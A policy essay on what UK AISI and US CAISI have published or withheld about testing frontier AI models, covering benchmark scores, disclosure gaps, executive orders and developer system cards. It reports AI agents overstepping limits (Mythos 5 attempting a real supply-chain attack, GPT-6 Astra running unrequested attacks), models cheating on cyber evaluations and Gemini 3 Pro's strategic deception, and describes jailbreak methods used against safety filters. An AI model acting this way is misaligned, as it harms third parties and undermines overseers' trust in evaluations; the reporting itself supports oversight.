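In mid-May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes six successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones and three in ten on Cooling Tower. The increase from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, because no model had completed that test before. The name "Mythos Preview" now covers at least two versions with different published results, so a cited score is ambiguous unless the version is given.

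That summer the AI Security Institute gave two more reasons to be careful with its cyber scores. In July it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model reaches the flag by a shortcut the testers did not intend, an automatic scorer may count it as a success. In a separate post, the institute showed that raising the limit on computing power changes both what a model can do in a test and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

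AISI also published results on several open-weight models, which anyone can download. In July it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It assessed another, Kimi K3, with CAISI and judged that model to be behind the leading American closed models. AISI doesn't need an access agreement to test these models, so their developers have much less power to prevent publication.

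### Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 AISI disclosed a failure of its own during a routine cyber evaluation. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task by themselves, had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October AISI named the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and said it had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on software or suppliers that other organisations rely on.

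AISI was unusually open about what it did next. The incident report covered the actions under way. A post on 1 October described changes to the security of its tests and the work still to do, and another on 23 October examined why the model had behaved as it did. AISI's reports on other models contain very little information of this kind. AISI can describe its own repairs without asking a developer, but it would probably need the company's help to describe changes to a commercial product. It also owed the people affected an explanation.

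The next named model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI reported on 28 September that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The subject of the test suggests that AISI designed it with the Mythos 5 incident in mind.

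AISI used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, so the figures do not estimate how often a customer would see such behaviour. According to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public got the result 25 days later.

### How AISI chooses, and what is missing

AISI has written little about how it decides what to publish. On its blog page, it offers to share "many" of its tools and findings. In May 2024, it described its published results as a selection and planned an outside panel to review future publications. That October, it wrote that it still had to work out with companies how much information to share. It wanted outsiders to trust its results and developers to be able to fix problems. These remarks cover how much to reveal about a test, but not why one model gets a public report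 and another does not.

AISI's 2026 reports on named models are mostly about cyber, with a few on how models behave when they act alone. AISI also works on biology, but no title or summary on its blog list up to 26 October 2026 mentions biology results for a named commercial model. The withholding that began with the upgraded Sonnet seems to have become normal practice.

The list also has no title or summary presenting test results for a named Google model. The AI Security Institute has named Google DeepMind among the companies it has worked with on testing, and ministers announced in October 2026 that it was evaluating Gemini 4 Argon. A Google model may still appear as a comparison in one of the posts, and developers have published some of the institute's findings in their own system cards.

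AISI tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 but published no report on the test. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Anthropic's statement that AISI had tested a near-final version and shared the results with the American institute. The post speculates that AISI had only shallow access, on the grounds that Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned more. AISI published nothing that would settle this. The model appeared in AISI's November report only as a comparison for its successor.

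AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year. By the end of November 2024, its two evaluation reports had given scores for nine models: the five identified by colour, the upgraded Sonnet and the three used for comparison. At least seven of the 16 were missing from those reports. Some may have been minor versions with nothing new to report, but outsiders can't check. Results may also be missing because AISI had no access to a model before its release, as with Mythos 5.1.

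The table sets AISI's main publications against the six items of disclosure. A dash marks an item that remains unconfirmed.

| Publication | Test took place | Model and version | Terms of access | Method | Results | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-name post, May 2024 | Yes | No | Public versions, standard interface | Yes | Yes | Findings sent to developers |
| Progress report, May 2024 | Yes | No | Before release, no details | No | No | No |
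| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Before release, length not given | Yes | Yes, except UK biology | Findings sent to Anthropic |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Before release, some protections missing | Yes | Yes, except UK biology | Findings sent to OpenAI |
| Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | Yes | Not in the headline findings | – | – | Trends across models | Safeguards improved, companies not named |
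| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Advice to organisations |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Mythos Preview follow-up, May 2026 | Yes | "Newer" checkpoint | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Mythos 5 incident, August to October 2026 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Account of the incident | AISI's own security changes |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Before release, cyber filters off | Yes | Yes | – |

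## What the United States has published and withheld

CAISI has published full reports on several Chinese models, each after the model's release. It has disclosed far less about the American models it tests under access agreements. Its last full reports on American models are the two it wrote with AISI in 2024.

### Reports on Chinese models up to May 2026

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations of them. CAISI published the first on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

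CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), some public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies. Testers ran local copies of DeepSeek's models instead of using the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. The results therefore don't reflect any filters that DeepSeek adds online.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. On Cybench, a set of cyber tasks, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 scored 40%, according to TechRepublic. The gap was wider in the security tests. One tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier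 models to follow the attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The tests support the claim that three DeepSeek models did worse than four American ones in the autumn of 2025, but they are not evidence that the American models were safe. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, made a broader claim when he said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

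The next report, on 12 December 2025, covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released five weeks earlier. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. CAISI also published the scores, which let readers check this summary, and they fit it poorly. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 36.7%. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, Kimi scored 93.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

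CAISI also measured political censorship. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked questions in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its nine benchmarks before it saw any results. Two were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions.

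To combine the nine benchmarks into one number, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model succeeds at the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 3^2.3, or 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

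CAISI measured the lag in months by finding an earlier American model with about the same ability as the Chinese one. That model was GPT-5, released about eight months before the Chinese model. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so its figure leaves out systems such as Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the best models in each country was probably larger than eight months.

CAISI's reports do not always favour American models. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks.

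### The evaluations without reports

When NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, the centre and its predecessor had published full reports on seven models. Two of them, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, were American. The others were DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and V4 Pro, and Kimi K2 Thinking. If each evaluation covers one model, more than 30 models had no public report.

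The unpublished share may be even higher. NIST gave the figure right after describing its agreements with American developers, so the count may exclude Chinese models. If so, CAISI had published full reports on at most two of the 40. The count could also include several tests of the same model, so CAISI may have tested fewer than 30 other models.

CAISI's other work included guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation and a study of how to monitor AI systems after deployment, according to NIST's list of the centre's updates as of 4 June 2026. The list also included an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before buying it, and an introduction to CAISI's collaboration with leading American developers. No entry announced a full report on an American model after the one on o1. The list is an imperfect record, however,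 since it does not appear to include the Kimi K2 Thinking report.

Since the centre became CAISI in June 2025, it has published full reports only on Chinese models that were already public, and it has not named the unreleased American models it tested. A model's nationality seems to affect whether CAISI publishes a full report more than whether the model has been released. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so CAISI could test it without the company's help, as it did with DeepSeek's models. CAISI used gpt-oss as a comparison in both of its 2025 reports but did not publish a report about it. It did the same with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which were also public.

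The AI Action Plan is the simplest explanation. It assigns CAISI to assess both American and foreign systems, but the instruction to publish, as NIST described it, concerns Chinese models. The access agreements may also contribute, since a critical report on gpt-oss could make OpenAI less helpful with its next model. The public record does not show how much either one matters.

A business can learn a good deal from these reports when choosing between a Chinese and an American model, but less when choosing between two American models. CAISI gives each American model's scores on capability benchmarks, but its 2025 summary pooled the American models' results on jailbreaking and hijacking.

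### The June order and the halt to public reports

CAISI's position weakened in the spring of 2026. In April, the White House asked its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. The Wall Street Journal reported this in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

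CAISI's 5 May announcement of its new access agreements disappeared from a US government website within six days, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Journal later reported that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order. The information remained public because NIST had also sent the announcement as an e-mail bulletin and a copy stayed online.

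Trump signed the order on 2 June. It does not authorise mandatory licensing, so the government cannot use it to make a developer wait out the 30-day access window.

The order made results less likely to become public, because much of the evidence about a covered model's cyber abilities would come from a classified process and the threshold for coverage is secret. Even if the government named a covered model, outsiders would not know how capable it had to be to qualify.

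About a week later, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models internally and work with other agencies. The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. In the comment the Journal quoted, a White House spokeswoman said numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

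The same sources described a dispute over control. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluation. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross wanted more influence. OpenAI had defended the centre in talks with the administration, so it evidently did not regard CAISI's reports as a serious threat to its business. This is unsurprising, because the companies named in them were its Chinese competitors.

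Analysts told the Journal that CAISI would probably stop sharing its findings if security agencies gained more control. But it continued to share findings on Chinese models, at least that summer.

### CAISI publishes again

The halt lasted about five weeks. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier. CAISI had finished the assessment on 8 July, while the administration was still working on its testing framework. Officials had therefore either lifted the halt early or made an exception.

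In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. It matched an American model about six months older in overall ability and one about four months older in cyber ability. Testers tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, whereas DeepSeek had done markedly worse the year before. The safeguards were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks.

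The report is also CAISI's most informative publication about American models since 2024. Together with the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, it allows a comparison of six models:

| Model | Developer | CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | ExploitBench (cyber) | PortBench (software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 32% (estimate) | – | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 39% | 21% | 42% |
| Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 46% | – | 60% |
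| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 48% | 38% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71% | 41% | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 66% | 57% | 80% |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of difficult capture-the-flag problems. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. PortBench, which CAISI has not made public, tests models on rewriting software in another programming language.

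Unusually, CAISI published Mythos Preview's scores under its real name although Anthropic had not released the model to the general public. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench is far larger than the stated margin of error, while GPT-5.5's lead on the capture-the-flag problems could be due to chance. Anyone who relied only on the capture-the-flag scores might have missed Mythos Preview's advantage on ExploitBench.

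CAISI also stated that, for these scores, it had tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, switched off, but with the refusals that developers train into the models left in place. It did not say when it had received Mythos Preview or what Anthropic had done with the findings. AISI had published a detailed evaluation of Mythos Preview in April, before CAISI released these scores.

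Six days later CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, four days before the date by which Moonshot AI planned to let people download the model, 27 July. Customers had been able to use it online since 16 July, but this is the closest CAISI has come in 2026 to publishing a full report on a model before its release.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the same assessment and 21% the previous week, which suggests that small differences between the reports are not meaningful. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps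 and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

The text identifies the leading models only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The institutes did not explain why they left out the names, although CAISI had named three American models in its report the previous week. The two best models finished The Last Ones in six and seven of ten attempts, but readers cannot tell which company built either one.

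Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. By late October NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI or NIST had therefore resumed publishing after the June halt, at least on Chinese models.

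ABC News nevertheless reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That could mean a second halt after the work on GLM-5.3, or it could refer to research other than short assessments of Chinese models. PBS News' version of the same Associated Press story, *AP sources* (2026), reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that office now decides what the centre may publish, CAISI's publications from the summer are a poor guide to what it will do next.

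### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department briefly barred foreign users from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It is not known to have published any test results in support of the ban, although CAISI, its own testing centre, could have supplied them.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, from the following month, includes scores for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, but not for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The unnamed American models in its Kimi K3 assessment, from the same month, might include one of those two, but a reader could not use an anonymous average to judge the ban.

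The ban has several possible explanations. Testers may have found a dangerous capability, or officials may have worried about foreign access to any model this powerful, whatever the tests showed. The administration's poor relations with Anthropic may also have contributed. It is equally unclear why the ban ended. The government may have received new safeguards, finished its tests or changed its mind.

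If the tests had found a fault that Anthropic then fixed, foreign customers would have reason to trust the models more after the ban than before it. If officials had instead acted on a general worry about foreign access, they could impose the same ban on any other American model without warning. A short statement on whether testing had prompted the ban would have helped customers without revealing how to misuse either model.

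### The unreleased testing framework

The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had still not released it on 10 September, CBS News reported. The framework is now the subject of a lawsuit.

Some of the framework may need to stay secret, because developers or foreign governments that knew the exact cyber threshold could train a model to score just below it. That reason applies less to the procedural rules, such as who sees the results, how a developer can dispute them and whether the government may publish them. Officials can describe part of the process openly, as the order does by giving the 30-day limit and naming the official who makes the designation.

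Without the framework's text, outsiders also cannot tell whether the government is following its own rules. In September, for example, the White House asked companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The framework may have authorised this request, forbidden it or not covered it.

### Bills in Congress

CAISI has no permanent basis in law. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that draft bills to give it one had not passed. A Commerce Secretary changed the centre's name and purpose in 2025, and White House officials were reportedly able to stop its publications a year later. A statute could protect the centre's existence without necessarily protecting its reports. To protect those, Congress would have to require publication and specify what the centre could leave out.

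The proposed American AI Security Act would legally require developers to submit their models even if they refuse to take part voluntarily, but the models would go to the NSA, which does most of its work in secret. The act could therefore lead to more tests without more public findings.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also issued a joint report on Chinese models, which warned of growing risks as the models improve. It found that their behaviour and security could differ from other models' in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If that is right, CAISI's public benchmark scores give an incomplete account even of the models it covers best. The committee's recommendations include finding out which Chinese models are running in the United States and sharing more information about threats. The report has a classified annex, so part of its evidence is also secret.

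### The White House Accord

In September 2026 several technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration on controlling their AI systems. The accord relies on the companies' own boards and on auditors they hire, so findings could also come from outside CAISI and the NSA.

Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to discuss how to carry it out. CNA (2026) summarised the dates that the White House announced:

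| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including checks that models do not access systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

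None of these commitments requires an auditor's findings to be made public. The companies agreed to announce a process for their controls, but the announcement could describe what a company intends to check without revealing what it finds. The board committee would review compliance, but it could do so privately, and the announced terms do not require it to send its conclusions to CAISI or Congress.

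An auditor who reports only to the company could still improve safety by finding a problem before release. But outsiders would have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found, and the company would have a reason to publicise good results and keep bad ones private. Since the company also hires the auditor, it might avoid a firm known for being difficult.

The White House disclosed one technical judgement after the meeting. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords and payments, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". As CNA reported it, the statement did not identify the models involved or describe any tests, so banks and software companies have no way to check the assessment.

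## Government findings that reach the public through developers

Even when a government publishes nothing about a test, the developer may disclose it. AISI and CAISI report their findings to the developer in private. The developer then decides whether its system card, the report it publishes with a model, will mention the test, name the testers or describe what they found. It can also publish a separate post, on its own or by arrangement with the government.

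The access agreement could restrict what the developer publishes, and it could also give the developer a right to review the government's report. The government may also have national security findings that it never shared with the developer. If a system card leaves out a government test, outsiders usually can't tell whether the developer or the government wanted it left out.

### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

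Two of the most detailed accounts appeared on 12 September 2025, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The AI Security Institute and NIST directed readers to these posts. The two institutes had stopped publishing joint reports the previous December, so the posts gave the public information about GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 that it was unlikely to get from the government.

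OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker take control of the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. It did not disclose how long the flaws had existed or whether anyone else had found them.

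AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. From May 2025 until GPT-5's release in August, it repeatedly looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response. The two met about once a week. AISI had access to versions of the models with reduced safeguards, prototypes of the filters, and the written reasoning of OpenAI's conversation-monitoring models. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the vulnerabilities let harmful material pass into or out of the product without triggering moderation.

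According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards "substantially strengthened" by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably ban an attacker before the attack was ready. OpenAI's account implies that AISI could still find such jailbreaks, but it gives no success rate.

Anthropic's post concerned its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They had models with every level of protection, from none to full, and could see the filters' scores as they worked. Anthropic described five kinds of finding:

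| What the government testers did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Got past the filters with false notes, such as a claim that a human had reviewed the material | Patched the flaw |
| Built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Restructured its safeguards |
| Disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters | Improved detection |
| Split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Improved the filters |
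| Built software that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one | Still using the result to improve safeguards |

Anthropic attributed most of this to "government red-teamers", so readers can't tell which institute found what. It also gave no success rates and did not say which flaws the testers found before release and which afterwards.

Both posts cover well the terms of access and what the developer did about the results, which AISI's own reports on named models mostly lack. The developer is in the best position to describe its repairs, but it also has a reason to choose flaws it has repaired, because those stories reflect well on everyone involved. Neither company described a flaw it had decided not to fix. OpenAI wrote that "some" of AISI's reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in enforcement and some to retraining of its filters, which leaves open whether every report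 led to a change.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's term for a system card. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the eighth commitment, companies promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

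A Google product head told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the model went into full production. By then, Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its safety information "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

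On 28 April Google added a longer account of its safety tests, which mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. The further technical reports that Google published up to June did not name them either, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. In May Google also renamed the model in the card from "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the "Preview" name to a newer version, according to a footnote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*. Even if Google had named its testers, readers would have needed to know which version the testers had.

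On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, with the dates of their tests.

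According to Nolan, Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, that AISI and other outsiders took part in the safety checks on its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after 25 March, so AISI's work was not a pre-deployment test, although many readers would take Google's reply to mean that it was. Google took about five months to confirm that AISI had received the model, and it still gave no findings.

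PauseAI's charge that Google broke the eighth commitment is strong for the period before this reply, when Google had not answered reporters' questions about government testing. It is weaker afterwards, because the commitment sets no deadline and does not require companies to disclose a test's dates or results. Its wording might even allow a company to name its testers once, for all its models. Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments has a statement of this kind, which lists AISI, CAISI and the research organisation METR among the outsiders who have tested its models.

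### Google's later reports

Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, announcing in the launch post, Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". In the same sentence, Google credits companies such as Apollo and Vaultis with "independent assessments" but does not say that AISI tested the model.

Google published the findings, some of them unflattering, in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Outside testers found that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". They rated its potential for misuse on radiological and nuclear risks as "moderate", the second of four levels. In chemistry and biology, they found that it could save time for trained users but gave others little help. The report attributes these results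 to "third party evaluator(s)", without giving their names or number. The launch post names AISI but includes no findings, so readers cannot tell which of the report's results, if any, came from AISI.

The outside testers evaluated an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google judged from its own tests that the final version was not materially more capable, and it said nearly all the outside results were consistent with its internal ones, but readers have to trust Google on both points.

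The table scores the developers' disclosures on the six items, counting only what they attribute to a government.

| Disclosure | Test took place | Model and version | Terms of access | Method | Results | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI post, September 2025 | Yes | Products named | Detailed | In outline | One success rate, other flaws in general terms | Yes, for some findings |
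| Anthropic post, September 2025 | Yes | Models named, filter versions not | Detailed | Types of attack | Types of flaw, no rates | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card, as updated in April 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro report and launch post, November 2025 | Early access only | Model named | "Early access", no dates | No | No | No |

The OpenAI and Anthropic posts had the advantage of covering only government testing, while Google had to cover everything else about a model as well. But length alone does not solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections for independent testing and for work with other third parties. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says it runs to 217 pages. He welcomed the length but often could not tell what the scores meant, and he accused Google of switching between two older models in its comparisons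 so that Argon always came out ahead.

These documents can also come out before government testing ends. AISI was still evaluating Gemini 4 Argon on 12 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists changes to other cards up to 5 November, shows that Google last updated this model's card on 13 October. The card could therefore contain AISI's early results at most. Any later findings would have to appear in a revised card, a separate post or a report from AISI.

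### What silence tells an outsider

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, consider sellers who can prove how good their product is but may choose to stay silent. They show why silence may not protect a seller with something to hide.

In a hypothetical case, a government scores models for safety from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and customers know that the government has tested every model. If all the developers stay silent, customers expect the average score, 50, so any developer with a higher score gains by publishing it. Once those developers have published, the remaining models average 25, so developers with scores between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. This continues until only a developer with the lowest score has no reason to publish.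 Customers can then assume that a silent developer's model received the lowest score.

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), considered what happens when outsiders don't know whether the seller has any information. In the testing example, some models are now untested, and their developers have no score to publish. A developer with a bad score can hide among them. Suppose the government has tested 60% of models, chosen at random. Developers publish any score above a cut-off *t*, the score at which publishing and silence leave customers with the same opinion of the model:

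*t* = (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)) / (0.4 + 0.6 × *t*/100).

The numerator adds up the scores of the models with no published result: the untested ones, averaging 50, and the tested ones below the cut-off, averaging *t*/2. The denominator is the share of all models with no published result. Solving for *t* gives about 39, so developers hide roughly the worst two-fifths of the test results, whereas they would hide almost none if everyone knew that all the models had been tested.

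A simpler example shows what customers should conclude about a particular model. Suppose half of 100 models are sound and half are unsound. The government tests 60% of each group, the test is always right, and developers publish only good results.

| | Sound models | Unsound models |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 30, results published | 30, silent |
| Not tested | 20, silent | 20, silent |

Seventy models have no published result and 50 of those are unsound, so the probability that a model without a published result is unsound is 50/70, or about 71%. If customers also know that the government tested the model, the probability is 100%, because every sound model that the government tested has a published result. If they know that the government did not test it, the probability falls back to 50%.

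A government could therefore make a developer's silence easier to interpret by publishing a list of the models it has tested, without scores, methods or company secrets. Readers could no longer mistake the 30 unsound models that took the test for untested ones, and they would have less reason to suspect that the 20 sound models that missed it were unsound. Journalists and members of parliament would also know which results to ask for. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, they spent months trying to establish whether a government had tested the model at all.

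Grossman and Milgrom's argument, applied literally, would be a poor guide to what AISI found in Gemini 2.5 Pro. After August 2025, customers knew that AISI had received the model and that Google had published no findings from AISI, which by that argument meant the findings were terrible. But Google may not have been free to publish them, and AISI may not have shared them all. AISI has withheld its own biology results even when it published the rest of a test, so customers can infer little about the model from a missing biology result. Publishing can also have drawbacks unrelated to the result, such as revealing how a filter works.

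The theory also treats a result as a single fact that a developer either publishes or withholds. A real test produces dozens of findings, and a developer can publish the favourable ones, summarise the others vaguely and credit them to unnamed evaluators. Customers would then not suspect the developer of staying silent, and a list of tested models does little against this because the developer appears to have reported on the test.

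Governments also do not choose models at random, because developers with worse models have more reason to refuse a voluntary test. Suppose the government in the last example tests 80% of the sound models and 40% of the unsound ones, which is still 60% overall. Of the 40 models it does not test, 30 are unsound. A customer who learns that a model was never tested should now worry more about it, since the probability that it is unsound is 75%, compared with 50% when the government chose at random.

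## The case for publishing

The main public campaign for disclosure in 2026 focused on the rules of American testing rather than the results. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to release the voluntary testing framework that the White House had finalised in August. They requested its standards, structure and operating details but did not ask for any model's scores, and they accepted that officials might have good reasons to withhold some of the framework. The signatories included conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity and pro-consumer ones such as Public Citizen (Gold, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework, told the court that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds (*Complaint*, 2026).

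Some arguments for publishing need only the rules, but others need results that these campaigners did not request.

| Purpose of publishing | What a government would have to publish | Does the model need a name? | Would a private report to a legislature do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking developers' claims | Model and version, terms of access, results, method in outline | Yes | No |
| Helping customers plan | The government's rules, and results for those comparing products | Only to compare products | No |
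| Warning operators of critical systems | Results, before release | Not always | No |
| Finding errors in the tests | Terms of access, method, detailed results | Only to repeat the test | Rarely |
| Judging the testing body | That tests took place, results, what followed | Usually not | Mostly |
| Guarding against favouritism | All of the six items except a detailed method, plus the rules and who got early access | Yes | Partly |

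### Checking developers' claims

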